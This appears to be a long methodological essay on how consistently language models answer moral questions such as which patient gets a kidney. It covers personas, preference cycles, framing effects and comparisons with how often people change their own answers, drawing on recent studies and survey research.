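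The average has to cover all the personas, weighted by how often the model adopts each one without instruction. Fixing only one persona can mislead. In the earlier mixture of two personas that choose patient A with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the overall variance is 0.21. Fixing the 0.9 persona lowers it to 0.09, while fixing the 0.5 persona raises it to 0.25.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, measured how much seven models' answers varied when the models were told to play a persona. The personas were people with low, moderate or high levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) symptoms. In each of 3,473 conversations, the model wrote a story about a day at work and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three language models that had not seen the instructions then rated the story on a matching scale. The analysis also included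 conversations with no assigned persona.

| Source of variance | Questionnaire | Ratings of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Language model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Format of the instructions | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Everything else, including repetition | 6.8% | 7.2% |

Repeated conversations under the same conditions therefore differed little. Resampling accounts for only part of the 7 per cent in the last row. That row also includes differences in how a format affected each persona, because the analysis assumed that a given format shifts every persona's scores equally. One format, for example, gave lower questionnaire scores than the others for the moderate persona and higher scores for the high one.

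The 90 per cent figure for the share of variation explained by personas can't be applied to the ethicist's resamples, because the experimenters created the differences between personas and made them large. The average questionnaire scores were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 for the three assigned personas and 14.7 without one. If these averages had been a tenth as far apart, with the same spread around each, the persona's share would have been about 11 per cent. The study shows that models can keep to an assigned persona, but this doesn't establish whether they adopt different personas when none is assigned.

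The conversations without an assigned persona are more relevant to the ethicist. Claude Sonnet 4.5's questionnaire scores had a standard deviation of 0.88 in these conversations, and 1.06, 0.80 and 1.21 with an assigned persona, so fixing the persona did not clearly reduce the spread. The comparison is rough, because the assigned personas came in three formats, which may have added some variation. Still, if Claude had been switching between personas with very different levels of symptoms, its scores without an assigned persona should have varied much more than they did. Such switching could explain DeepSeek V3.2's standard deviation of 6.28 without an assigned persona, but so could a single persona that answers the questionnaire erratically. We can't infer much from either result about how a model weighs waiting time against years of life.

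Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also measured personas three times during conversations of 18 turns. Stable differences between conversations accounted for 5.5 per cent of the variance in the questionnaire scores and 5.7 per cent in the ratings, after controlling for the persona, the language model and the format. Two conversations with the same assigned persona can therefore differ throughout, much as two interviews with one person can differ because of her mood. So the ethicist cannot infer that different conversations have different personas just because answers within a conversation are correlated.

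The longer conversations also show that a model instructed to adopt a persona can keep describing itself as that character while behaving less and less like it. Between turns 6 and 18, the high-symptom persona's questionnaire scores hardly changed, but the ratings of what it wrote fell by 3.5 points.

### Cycles among three patients

Suppose a third patient, C, also needs the kidney, and the ethicist asks the model to choose between two patients at a time. Over many conversations, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking of the three patients agrees with all of them. If a single doctor stated all three preferences at once, we would call her irrational.

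But the cycle may not belong to anyone. Suppose that the model adopts three equally common personas, each with a consistent ranking:

| Ranking, best claim first | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A | B | C |

Each persona is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the ethicist pools their answers. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. A count of cycles therefore cannot show whether one respondent is inconsistent or several consistent respondents have been pooled. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), for example, reports how often language models produced such cycles when judging long answers to questions. The rate was 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. If the ethicist drew one answer per pair from the three personas above, in separate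 conversations, she would find a cycle a third of the time.

A mixture of consistent rankings cannot produce just any pattern, however. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, use a condition called the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Any mixture of consistent rankings must meet this condition because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. If 90 per cent of rankings put A above B and 90 per cent put B above C, at least 80 per cent do both and so put A above C. The three personas just meet the condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.7, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce them. The condition has to hold for every way of labelling the options, and with more than five options a full test needs further inequalities.

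Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the condition with a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places each time they meet. The adviser's choices form a two-to-one cycle like the one above because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place closer to where she has just taught. Another adviser chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C 70 per cent. His majority choices form a ranking, but he cannot be drawing on a mixture of rankings, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. A student who looked only at majorities would suspect the first adviser, rather than the second, of lacking consistent rankings.

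But the first adviser is one person, and her choices are still a mixture. Several respondents can therefore pass the test, and so can one respondent whose point of view changes. Even a completely undecided respondent who tosses a coin for every pair would pass, because three probabilities of 0.5 give 0.5, well within the limit. Failing the test is more informative, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has cyclical preferences, because the inequality doesn't allow for slips. A respondent with the single ranking A, B, C who slips 10 per cent of the time on two of the pairs and 30 per cent of the time on the third would give the second adviser's figures.

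People's choices are mostly consistent with a mixture. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of choices pooled across participants and found 12 that no mixture could match exactly, but only four of those mismatches were statistically significant. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, by Ranyard and Taylor, reviews six replications of a famous lottery experiment and reports that many individuals predictably violated the majority version of transitivity. As the first adviser shows, such violations alone do not rule out a mixture.

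### Cycle tests on language models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, ran this test on ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, now old models. The models chose between gambles, making each choice with no memory of the others. The data gave substantial evidence against a mixture of rankings in only 10 of 300 combinations of model, gambles and question format, all involving versions trained as assistants. But each pair of gambles had only 20 answers, too few to reveal small violations.

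In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable result with newer models. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty, which gives 21 pairs of principles. Six levels of severity and two orders of presentation gave 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the network's output, so they did not have to estimate them by resampling.

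Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, while the majority choices in 36 sets fitted a single ranking. This counts against the idea that these models draw on a population of consistent moral outlooks. But the test is very strict. Song and colleagues report that with five options, only 5 per cent of all possible sets of probabilities fit a mixture, and the share shrinks as options are added. The probabilities contained no sampling error, so a violation of any size counted as a failure, and a slight preference for the option labelled "1" could cause one. The models also had to answer with a single number and no reasoning, so the result may not apply to a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

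When Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 sets for each model, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini was one of them, although none of its individual sets had fitted a mixture. Averaging can hide violations because it often pulls probabilities towards one half. If one set has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 and another has 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, both break the inequality, but their averages are all 0.5, which satisfies it. Pooling can also create a cycle that no respondent has, as in the Condorcet paradox. Song and colleagues combined the two orders of presentation before testing, which may partly explain why they found so few violations.

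The main alternative to a mixture is one ranking with noise. *Utility Engineering* (2025) takes this view, giving each outcome a utility that varies around an average. It reports that the preferences of larger models contain fewer cycles. The triangle inequality cannot distinguish the two views, because each draw of the utilities ranks the outcomes, so the answers are a mixture of rankings.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) therefore uses a stricter condition. If a respondent chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time, because A is further ahead of C than B is. The researchers tested seven open-weight models on 50 items in each of four tasks: judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should kill, which city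 had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. Nearly all the combinations of model and task violated the condition by more than a single noisy ranking would explain. The violations remained when the researchers analysed one wording and one order of presentation at a time.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, can explain the choices. This follows only if every option has the same kind of noise, as their test assumes. Suppose one respondent always scores A at 2 and B at 1, while C's score averages 0 but fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because C's prognosis is hard to judge. The respondent always prefers A to B but prefers A to C only 84 per cent of the time. That violates the test's condition, although the respondent has one stable ranking of the average scores.

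They then fitted two models to some of the pairs, a single noisy ranking and a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own noise, and used both to predict the choices for the remaining pairs. The mixture did as well or better in most cases, with the largest gains for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 is hard to trust because it is almost at the maximum of five, and the method became less accurate at five rankings in trials with simulated data.

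These findings are compatible with those of Wasson and colleagues, and would be even if the models and tasks had been the same. Chawla and colleagues showed that several rankings often predict choices better than one does, but they did not test whether any mixture fits the choices exactly. A mixture could easily fit better than a single ranking and still not fit exactly.

A ranking also doesn't have to represent a persona. It took several rankings to describe DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations, too. Denver was third among the American cities on the list in two of these rankings and 41st in the most common one. This looks like confusion about Denver rather than disagreement between characters with different values. The researchers attribute multiple rankings to confusion in factual tasks and to a plurality of values in moral tasks, but they note that they have no independent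 evidence of what the rankings represent.

Such evidence could come from looking for cycles across branches of the same conversation. These studies ran each comparison in a separate conversation, so they couldn't show whether one ranking governed a whole conversation. The ethicist could have the model write an opening and then ask about A and B, B and C, and A and C in three branches from it. If each opening settles the model on one of the three rankings in the table, the answers from a single opening will never form a cycle. If the model instead decides each pair independently, with the same two-to-one leanings, a third of the openings will produce a cycle (8/27 + 1/27).

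## Answers that change when the question is reworded

Resampling repeats the same prompt, while paraphrasing changes the wording but not the relevant reasons. Suppose a model must decide which of two patients gets the only available kidney. Asked "Who should receive the kidney?", it chooses patient A 70 per cent of the time. Asked "Who should be turned away?", it faces the same decision, but A gets the kidney only 40 per cent of the time.

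Psychologists call it a framing effect when rewording a question changes the answer. In a single agent, this is a clearer fault than random variation. Choosing at random between nearly equal claims can be fair, but not if the person writing the question can change the odds through its wording.

Taking a majority vote over more resamples makes the problem worse. The majority of eleven replies favours A about 92 per cent of the time with the first wording and 25 per cent with the second, a gap more than twice as wide as for single replies. Voting corrects occasional lapses because they are in the minority, but a framing effect can change which answer is in the majority.

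Some shifts are reasonable, though, because people choose their words for a purpose and a listener can learn from the choice. A colleague who asks who should be turned away may be hinting that refusing a patient needs defending. A shift is harder to justify when the listener could learn almost nothing from the rewording. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) describes an experiment in which Oh and Demberg changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" in moral dilemmas. That change alone reversed many of the preferences that earlier researchers had found in GPT models.

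### When a different persona answers

On the persona reading, the wording could change what a persona says or which persona the model adopts, which are the two factors of the mixture formula. Perhaps talk of turning someone away resembles texts about emergency medicine and makes the model more likely to adopt a persona who ranks patients by years of life. If that persona would choose B with either wording, and the usual one would choose A with either wording, neither is subject to a framing effect. The shift from 70 to 40 per cent comes entirely from how often the model adopts each persona.

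This excuses the personas but not the process that selects them. Suppose a hospital has two doctors, each perfectly consistent, and a receptionist who sends cases on white forms to one and cases on blue forms to the other. The relatives of a patient who was harmed because the case came on a blue form could fairly complain about the hospital, though not about either doctor's consistency. The excuse is stronger for a plain resample, where chance selects the persona and nobody can steer the selection by rewording the question.

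Letting the wording select which character answers would be defensible if the wording affected who should answer. If the ethicist asks what a hospital chaplain would say, a different character should reply, perhaps with a different verdict. But that request is not a paraphrase of her original question, because a true paraphrase leaves all the relevant reasons unchanged, including any reasons for consulting one adviser rather than another.

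The excuse fails if one persona answers differently when the wording changes. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) tested for this in five open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They assigned the models 41 personas, such as a lawyer or a religious person, and gave them multiple-choice questions in 48 settings, which combined four ways of assigning the persona, four question formats and three temperatures. For the same persona, accuracy differed between two settings by 1.0 to 6.6 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Even in the steadiest model, a persona got about 53 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly in at least one setting wrong in another.

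The kind of persona made little difference to the instability. Switching between assigned personas can't explain these results, because every comparison was between settings with the same assigned persona. However, the instruction may not have fully fixed the persona. Most of the questions tested knowledge rather than values, so a persona's moral outlook may be more or less stable than its accuracy.

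### Test-retest and parallel-forms reliability

Parallel-forms reliability is the agreement between versions of a test that have different wording but the same content. Lin describes how to measure it for language models separately from test-retest reliability. For the retest, the researcher runs the whole test in fresh sessions, perhaps 5 to 100 times, or until the average score is precise enough. For parallel forms, the researcher varies the phrasing, answer labels, option order and punctuation. Retesting a model without memory shows only how much its answers to the same input vary, not whether a trait lasts, as it would for a person. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of that variation but doesn't show whether rewording would change the answer, so a model that answers A ten times out of ten may still switch to B after a single paraphrase.

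The usual statistic does not carry over to a single model. Testers of people correlate scores on one form with scores on the other across many respondents, and one model treated as one respondent supplies only one pair of scores. A researcher can count how often the answer stays the same instead, but that count needs a baseline. Let p be the probability of A with the first wording and q the probability with the second. One answer to each wording will differ with probability

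p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

The model's verdict changes in 54 per cent of trials when the question is reworded. But two answers to the same wording also differ 42 per cent of the time for the first wording and 48 per cent for the second, or 45 per cent on average. Rewording therefore adds only 9 percentage points, and most of the changes would have happened without it. This excess always equals (p − q)², here 0.3², where p and q are the probabilities of a given verdict under the two wordings.

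### Wording and sampling compared

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had twelve models list uses for a plastic bottle. They gave each model ten prompts and drew 100 replies to each prompt. An automated system rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers counted the ideas in each reply.

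| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Prompts affecting models differently | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Resampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 10.8 per cent is what remains after subtracting the other three figures in its column from 100. Someone who uses only one model can ignore the first row and add the second to the third. On average, the prompt then accounts for about 82 per cent of the remaining variance in originality but only 31 per cent of the remaining variance in the number of ideas. So even within one experiment, whether wording or sampling matters more depends on what is measured.

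The 36.4 per cent also does not measure framing. One prompt began by telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. A model that becomes more original in response has followed an instruction. Four of the other prompts made only minor changes to the baseline, such as rephrasing it or adding spelling errors, and led to about the same originality. None of the prompts asked for more or fewer ideas, which may be why they had so little effect on the number of ideas.

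Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave twelve models ten questions about values from international surveys, including how justifiable abortion is and how important God is. They repeated one prompt with ten random seeds to measure the effect of sampling, and used 30 prompts to measure the effect of wording. The 30 prompts combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen". Nguyen and Ahmad added the standard deviation across seeds to the standard deviation across prompts and divided the sum by the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, so in those cases the noise exceeded the differences between models that researchers interpret as cultural.

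Adding the two standard deviations makes this a strict test. If each were 0.6 and the differences between models had a standard deviation of 1, the ratio would be 1.2. Independent sources of noise combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which would give 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this and chose the sum as an upper limit.

They describe the seeds' contribution as generally modest, but their set-up understates it for the commercial models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 0 on every question because they ran the model at deterministic settings. Yet under 25 of the other 29 prompts, Claude answered the question about homosexuality differently than under the reference prompt. The standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so the changes were probably small, and counting them can make a model look more erratic than it is.

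Friendly and combative prompts also both shifted the models, on average, towards self-expression and secular values on a map that places countries by their values. Mistral 7B moved by as much as 2.4 units, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries, while Qwen2.5-3B hardly moved. More resamples would average out sampling noise, but not this shift. However, some of the 30 prompts are doubtful paraphrases, because a "world citizen" might have reason to answer a question about national pride differently.

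Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used closer paraphrases, keeping the task, scoring rules and answer format constant. In one application, three language models judged whether 141 replies from other models were safe. The wording of the judges' instructions by itself accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variance, while differences between the judges accounted for 43.8 per cent. But another 12.4 per cent came from wordings that affected the judges differently. If a wording makes one judge stricter and another more lenient, the average may hardly change even though the wording affects both. In a second application, a multiple-choice knowledge test, all wording effects together accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four wordings.

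Guerra-Solano and Li found a less reassuring result for multiple-choice questions, where the question's format caused more instability than the temperature did. Their formats differed in more than wording, since some required an explanation and others only the answer. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 also differs from resampling at a fixed temperature, so their comparison doesn't show how the effect of rewording compares in size with that of resampling.

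### Why the shares differ so much

The shares of variance depend first on which prompts the researcher includes. If the ethicist uses her two wordings equally often, the variance of a single answer is 0.2475, of which the difference between the wordings contributes 0.0225, or 9 per cent. Suppose she adds a third prompt that gives the model a reason to answer differently, by telling it to consider only years of life, and the model always chooses B. If she uses all three equally often, the share due to prompts rises to 35 per cent, even though the model's response to the first two hasn't changed.

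Shares of variance also depend on whether they describe single answers or averages. Haase and colleagues divided up the variance of individual replies, whereas Messing's percentages concern the variance of an average over many replies. If the ethicist picks one of her two original wordings at random and averages 100 resamples, the sampling variance falls from 0.225 to 0.00225, but the 0.0225 from wording remains. Wording then accounts for 91 per cent of the variance of her average, compared with 9 per cent for a single answer. Messing likewise found that repeating the same call contributed less than 0.5 per cent to the variance of the average, although it was a large source of variation for individual items. A low share for resampling in an analysis of averages therefore does not show that a model would give the same answer twice.

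The most useful figures for the ethicist are p and q themselves, for a set of prompts that she has checked are fair paraphrases. She can see directly from them how much the wording changes the model's answers, and they stay the same when someone adds another prompt to the study.

### Framing effects in people

An experimenter can test people for framing effects by giving each wording to a different group. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral Framing Effects Within Subjects* (2021) that such between-subject designs cannot by themselves accurately show the extent of framing effects on moral judgement, or whether those effects make moral judgements unreliable. They therefore ran within-subject studies, in which the same people respond to both wordings.

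Comparing groups of doctors, as in the kidney case, doesn't show how many would change their answer if the question were reworded, and the reliability of a typical doctor's judgement depends on that number. If 70 per cent of one group choose A with the first wording and 40 per cent of a similar group choose A with the second, at least 30 per cent of doctors would answer the two wordings differently. The figure could be as high as 90 per cent, with 60 per cent switching from A to B and 30 per cent from B to A. Even if both groups chose A 70 per cent of the time, up to 60 per cent of doctors could be switching, 30 per cent in each direction.

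In a within-subject design, where the same person answers both wordings, a doctor could remember her first answer and repeat it, which would hide a framing effect. She could also waver between answers regardless of the wording, and this could be mistaken for a framing effect.

### People and models on alternate forms

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, made the comparison with people directly. They took three questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values, and had GPT-5 reword every item. Two researchers then corrected the new versions to preserve the meaning. Seventeen models answered both forms, with five runs each at their default temperatures, and so did 144 people in the United States. The score is the share of answers that stayed the same. For the models it came out as follows, with each model's score averaged over its five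 runs:

| Questionnaire | Least consistent model | Average of the 17 models | Most consistent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Racism | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Moral values | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The typical model therefore changed about four answers in ten. Jung and colleagues still call this acceptable for most models, because they fell within the range of the human participants. Only four models fell below that range, all on the racism questionnaire. Two small Gemma models did so in all five runs, Llama 3.1 8B did in three, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychological experiments, did in one.

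That standard is lenient because a model could be less consistent than most participants and still pass, as long as it would not have counted as a statistical outlier among them. The human scores may also be too high, since people answered both forms in one session and may have remembered some of their first answers, though other questionnaires came in between. The models received each item separately, without their earlier answers. Because each person answered each form only once, the human scores do not separate the effect of rewording from the ordinary variation in a person's answers.

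Jung and colleagues also reversed the order of the answer options without changing the wording. On average, the models kept about as many answers as they had after rewording, but a few kept far fewer. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. Gemma 3 1B kept none on the racism questionnaire, which could happen if it chose options mainly by their position. The researchers did not run this test on people. They expected a score near 1 because earlier work had found that the order has little effect on human answers. But a respondent who wavers would score below 1 even if the order had no effect, so sampling could again explain part of the shortfall.

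Even if a model answered consistently, it might not act on the values it reports. Models with lower sexism scores tended to use more stereotyped language when they wrote reference letters for men and women. There was a similar mismatch between models' scores on the racism questionnaire and how they recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users.

### The human design that matches a paraphrase test

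Jung and colleagues explicitly treat each model as an individual. On that view, a paraphrase test is like a within-subject experiment, because the same model is given both wordings, as the same doctor would be. Such experiments are difficult with people because they remember their earlier answers, but opening a new conversation for each wording removes that memory for a model. The closest human experiment would give the same doctors both wordings, far enough apart that they have mostly forgotten their first answers. It would also repeat each wording to the same doctors to measure how often their answers change without rewording. The framing effect is the number of changed answers above that baseline. For each doctor, the expected excess is (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of giving a particular answer under each wording. This is never negative, so doctors who shift in opposite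 directions cannot cancel each other out.

If the model is a mixture of personas, separate conversations turn the ethicist's test into a between-subject experiment. She learns the overall share of A for each wording, but two personas that shift in opposite directions could leave both shares at 70 per cent. To detect such shifts, she would have to branch the conversation after an opening that settles the persona and put one wording in each branch, so that both wordings reach the same persona and the design is within-subject again. An experiment that gives different wordings to different groups of people measures how far the wording moves a population's average, so it is a fair comparison for the model's overall share of A but not for any one respondent's consistency.

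## The comparison with one person asked twice

If the ethicist's ten answers came from one respondent, we should ask whether that respondent changes its answer more often than a person would. Researchers have asked the same people the same moral questions more than once, and two research groups used the ethicist's problem of one kidney and two patients.

### How often people change their answers

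In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people recruited online to choose which of two patients should get the only kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, years on the waiting list and number of elderly dependants. Participants could attend up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs, six of which appeared in every session. In the larger of the two studies, the 52 people who answered enough questions to be included in the analysis saw each of those six pairs twice per session.

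The researchers defined a person's stability on a pair as the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Stability was at least 99 per cent on the three pairs with an obvious answer. It averaged 86 to 88 per cent on the three hard pairs, so people gave their less usual answer 12 to 14 per cent of the time. On the one pair in the smaller study that really divided people, they did so 10 per cent of the time. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent.) Some people split evenly on a hard pair and others never changed their answer, but only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs. The standard deviation on the hard pairs was about 14 percentage points, so someone who split seven to three would have been less stable than most participants, but not exceptionally so.

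Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with more people and more features. They analysed 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, and measured stability in the same way. On average, people gave their less frequent answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. People in general may be less consistent than this, because 1,227 participants had passed the attention checks and those who kept coming back were perhaps more careful than the rest.

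Boerstler and colleagues built on a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in which 288 people read six sacrificial dilemmas and rated on a seven-point scale whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. The participants rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, and most did so a third time after another week. The test-retest correlation between the first two rounds was 0.66. About 49 per cent of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average. In 14 per cent of cases the rating crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse.

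A much larger estimate comes from people's online writing. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users and had GPT-4o fill in personality, values, motivation and risk questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. They attribute 72 to 74 per cent of the variance in the scores to differences between posts by the same writer, and the rest to differences between writers.

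This does not mean that people's opinions are mostly unstable, because the posts came from different communities, where the same person might ask for help with depression in one and about her pension in another. The within-writer share also includes all the measurement error, which may be large. Harry and colleagues used two methods to extract features from the posts, and the methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.06 on average. They point out that the scores varied between communities in ways that psychologists would expect, which is some evidence that the variation is not all error. But the study measures how differently people come across in different settings, whereas the ethicist keeps the setting fixed.

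### Converting between measures of change

The kidney studies report how often a person gives her less usual answer, while the study of sacrificial dilemmas reports how often two answers fall on opposite sides. A respondent who chooses patient A 70 per cent of the time gives her less usual answer 30 per cent of the time, but two of her answers, picked at random, disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Comparing the model's 42 per cent with Boerstler and colleagues' 14 per cent would therefore make the model look far less consistent than it is.

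The minority share also depends on how many times the researcher asks. A person who tosses a coin will rarely split exactly five to five in ten answers, and the measure treats whichever answer happens to be ahead as her usual one. The expected figures are:

| Long-run share of A | Two answers disagree | Minority share, 2 answers | Minority share, 6 answers | Minority share, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
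| 90% | 18% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 42% | 21% | 27% | 29% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 34% | 38% |

One advantage of measuring disagreement between pairs of answers is that its expected value does not depend on the number of answers. For a whole group, converting between this measure and the average minority share requires knowing how inconsistency is spread among people. Suppose the average minority share is 14 per cent. If everyone is equally inconsistent, two answers from the same person disagree 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). If instead 28 per cent of people choose between two answers with equal probability and the rest never change, two answers from the same person disagree only 14 per cent of the time on average.

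Boerstler and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of stability, which together give the probability that two answers from the same person disagree on one of their hard pairs. On one such pair, the minority share averaged 0.136 with a standard deviation of 0.144, so that probability was 2 × (0.136 − 0.136² − 0.144²), or about 19 per cent.

| Respondent | Published measure | Two answers disagree |
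|---|---|---|
| People, hard kidney pairs (Boerstler and colleagues) | Minority share of 12–14% | 17–20% |
| People, steadiest kidney pair (Keswani and colleagues) | Minority share of about 6% | 6–11% |
| People, least steady kidney pair (Keswani and colleagues) | Minority share of about 20% | 20–32% |
| People, sacrificial dilemmas | Crossed the midpoint in 14% of cases | 14% |
| The model in the kidney example | Minority share of 30% | 42% |

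On this common measure, the three sets of human data look fairly similar, and a model that split seven to three would change its answer about twice as often as people did on the hard kidney pairs. But the model's case is made up, and it may be harder or easier than the kidney pairs.

In the sacrificial dilemmas, 49 per cent of ratings moved, so 51 per cent matched exactly. That rate cannot be compared directly with a match rate from the kidney case, because an exact match is harder to achieve on a seven-point scale than on a choice between two patients. A correlation or an intraclass correlation also depends on how much the respondents differ from each other. On the hard kidney pair with the 19 per cent figure, 53 per cent of all answers favoured one patient and 47 per cent the other, so two answers from the whole pool disagreed about half the time. The intraclass correlation was therefore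 about 0.6 (1 − 0.19/0.50). If nearly everyone had favoured the same patient, the same 19 per cent would have given a much lower value.

Boerstler and colleagues also compared people with themselves and with each other by fitting statistical models to their choices. In the larger study, models fitted to two sessions of the same person predicted the same choice for 79.6 per cent of possible pairs, and models of two different people did so for 73.4 per cent. The researchers find this small gap surprising. It probably understates how much steadier one person is than a group, because the between-person models were trained on all of a person's sessions, while the within-person models were each trained on only one. Even for a simulated respondent who always followed a fixed rule, models from two sessions agreed on only 88.6 per cent of pairs.

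### Error, no attitude or a sample of considerations

Political scientists have long argued about what it means when people change their answers to a repeated question. Philip Converse studied Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and found that many of them changed sides. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he argued that large numbers of people have no attitude on such questions and answer more or less at random. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the answers fitted a model in which a minority had perfectly stable opinions and the majority answered as if at random.

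In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen argued instead that people have fairly fixed attitudes, but that vague questions add error each time someone turns an attitude into an answer. After he corrected for this error, opinions looked very stable.

A single retest cannot distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose that two thirds of people have a settled answer, evenly divided between yes and no, and the rest toss a coin. The test-retest correlation will be about 0.67, as it will if everyone has a fixed attitude and a third of the variance in their ratings is error. That is close to the 0.66 found for the sacrificial dilemmas. Waiting longer before the retest does not help, because under both accounts the correlation stays the same over time. If people changed their minds between the rounds, it should fall as the interval grows.

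Keswani and colleagues found a weak sign of such drift. Models fitted to two of a person's sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12). The researchers also argue that the changes are not just random noise, because people changed their answers more often on pairs of patients they found difficult. This argument is weaker, because a little random error in comparing patients would reverse close decisions much more often than easy ones, so noise alone predicts the same pattern. Boerstler and colleagues also found this pattern, and add that a person who is indifferent between two patients may pick either one without changing how she decides.

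Asking a third time gives a better test of whether people changed their minds for good. Suppose a yes-or-no answer depends only on a person's fixed leaning and on chance. If her first two answers differ, the third is equally likely to match either one, whatever her leaning. People should therefore reverse half of all changes in the third round, whereas a change of mind that came from reflection should usually last.

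In the sacrificial dilemmas, judgements that had crossed the midpoint between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it in the third, compared with judgements that had not. The researchers take this as evidence that most changes did not come from reflection. But an odds ratio of 5 does not mean that most changes were reversed. If 14 per cent of judgements crossed the midpoint each time, a ratio of 5 would mean that about 37 per cent of those that crossed the first time then crossed back. If half had crossed back, the ratio would be about 11. This calculation is rough because the published ratio also adjusts for differences between participants, but it allows for some lasting changes of mind.

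The other evidence against reflection is more direct. About 16 per cent of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for only about 19 per cent of the judgements that crossed the midpoint. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking did not predict whose judgements changed. People may not notice or remember why they changed their minds, as the choice blindness experiments suggest, but nothing in these results indicates that reflection was the main cause.

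In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that most people hold many considerations that point in different directions, rather than either one true attitude or none. People answer a question based on whichever considerations come to mind, and different ones may come to mind the next time and produce a different answer. Zaller and Feldman supported this with interviews in which people described what they were thinking about as they answered. Those who mentioned conflicting considerations were less consistent from one interview to the next.

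On this account, a person works rather like a sampler. Suppose 70 per cent of the considerations that might occur to a doctor favour patient A. If she thinks of only one, she chooses A 70 per cent of the time. If she thinks of three and goes with the majority, she chooses A 78 per cent of the time, and with five she does so 84 per cent of the time. The model that opened its reply with waiting time, tissue match, urgency or years of life, and then chose the patient which that consideration favoured, behaved like the doctor who thinks of only one.

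However, the doctor's answers are not independent. If she has just lost a young patient, she may keep thinking about years of life for weeks, so two answers on the same afternoon should agree more often than two a month apart. By contrast, the model starts every new conversation from the same probabilities.

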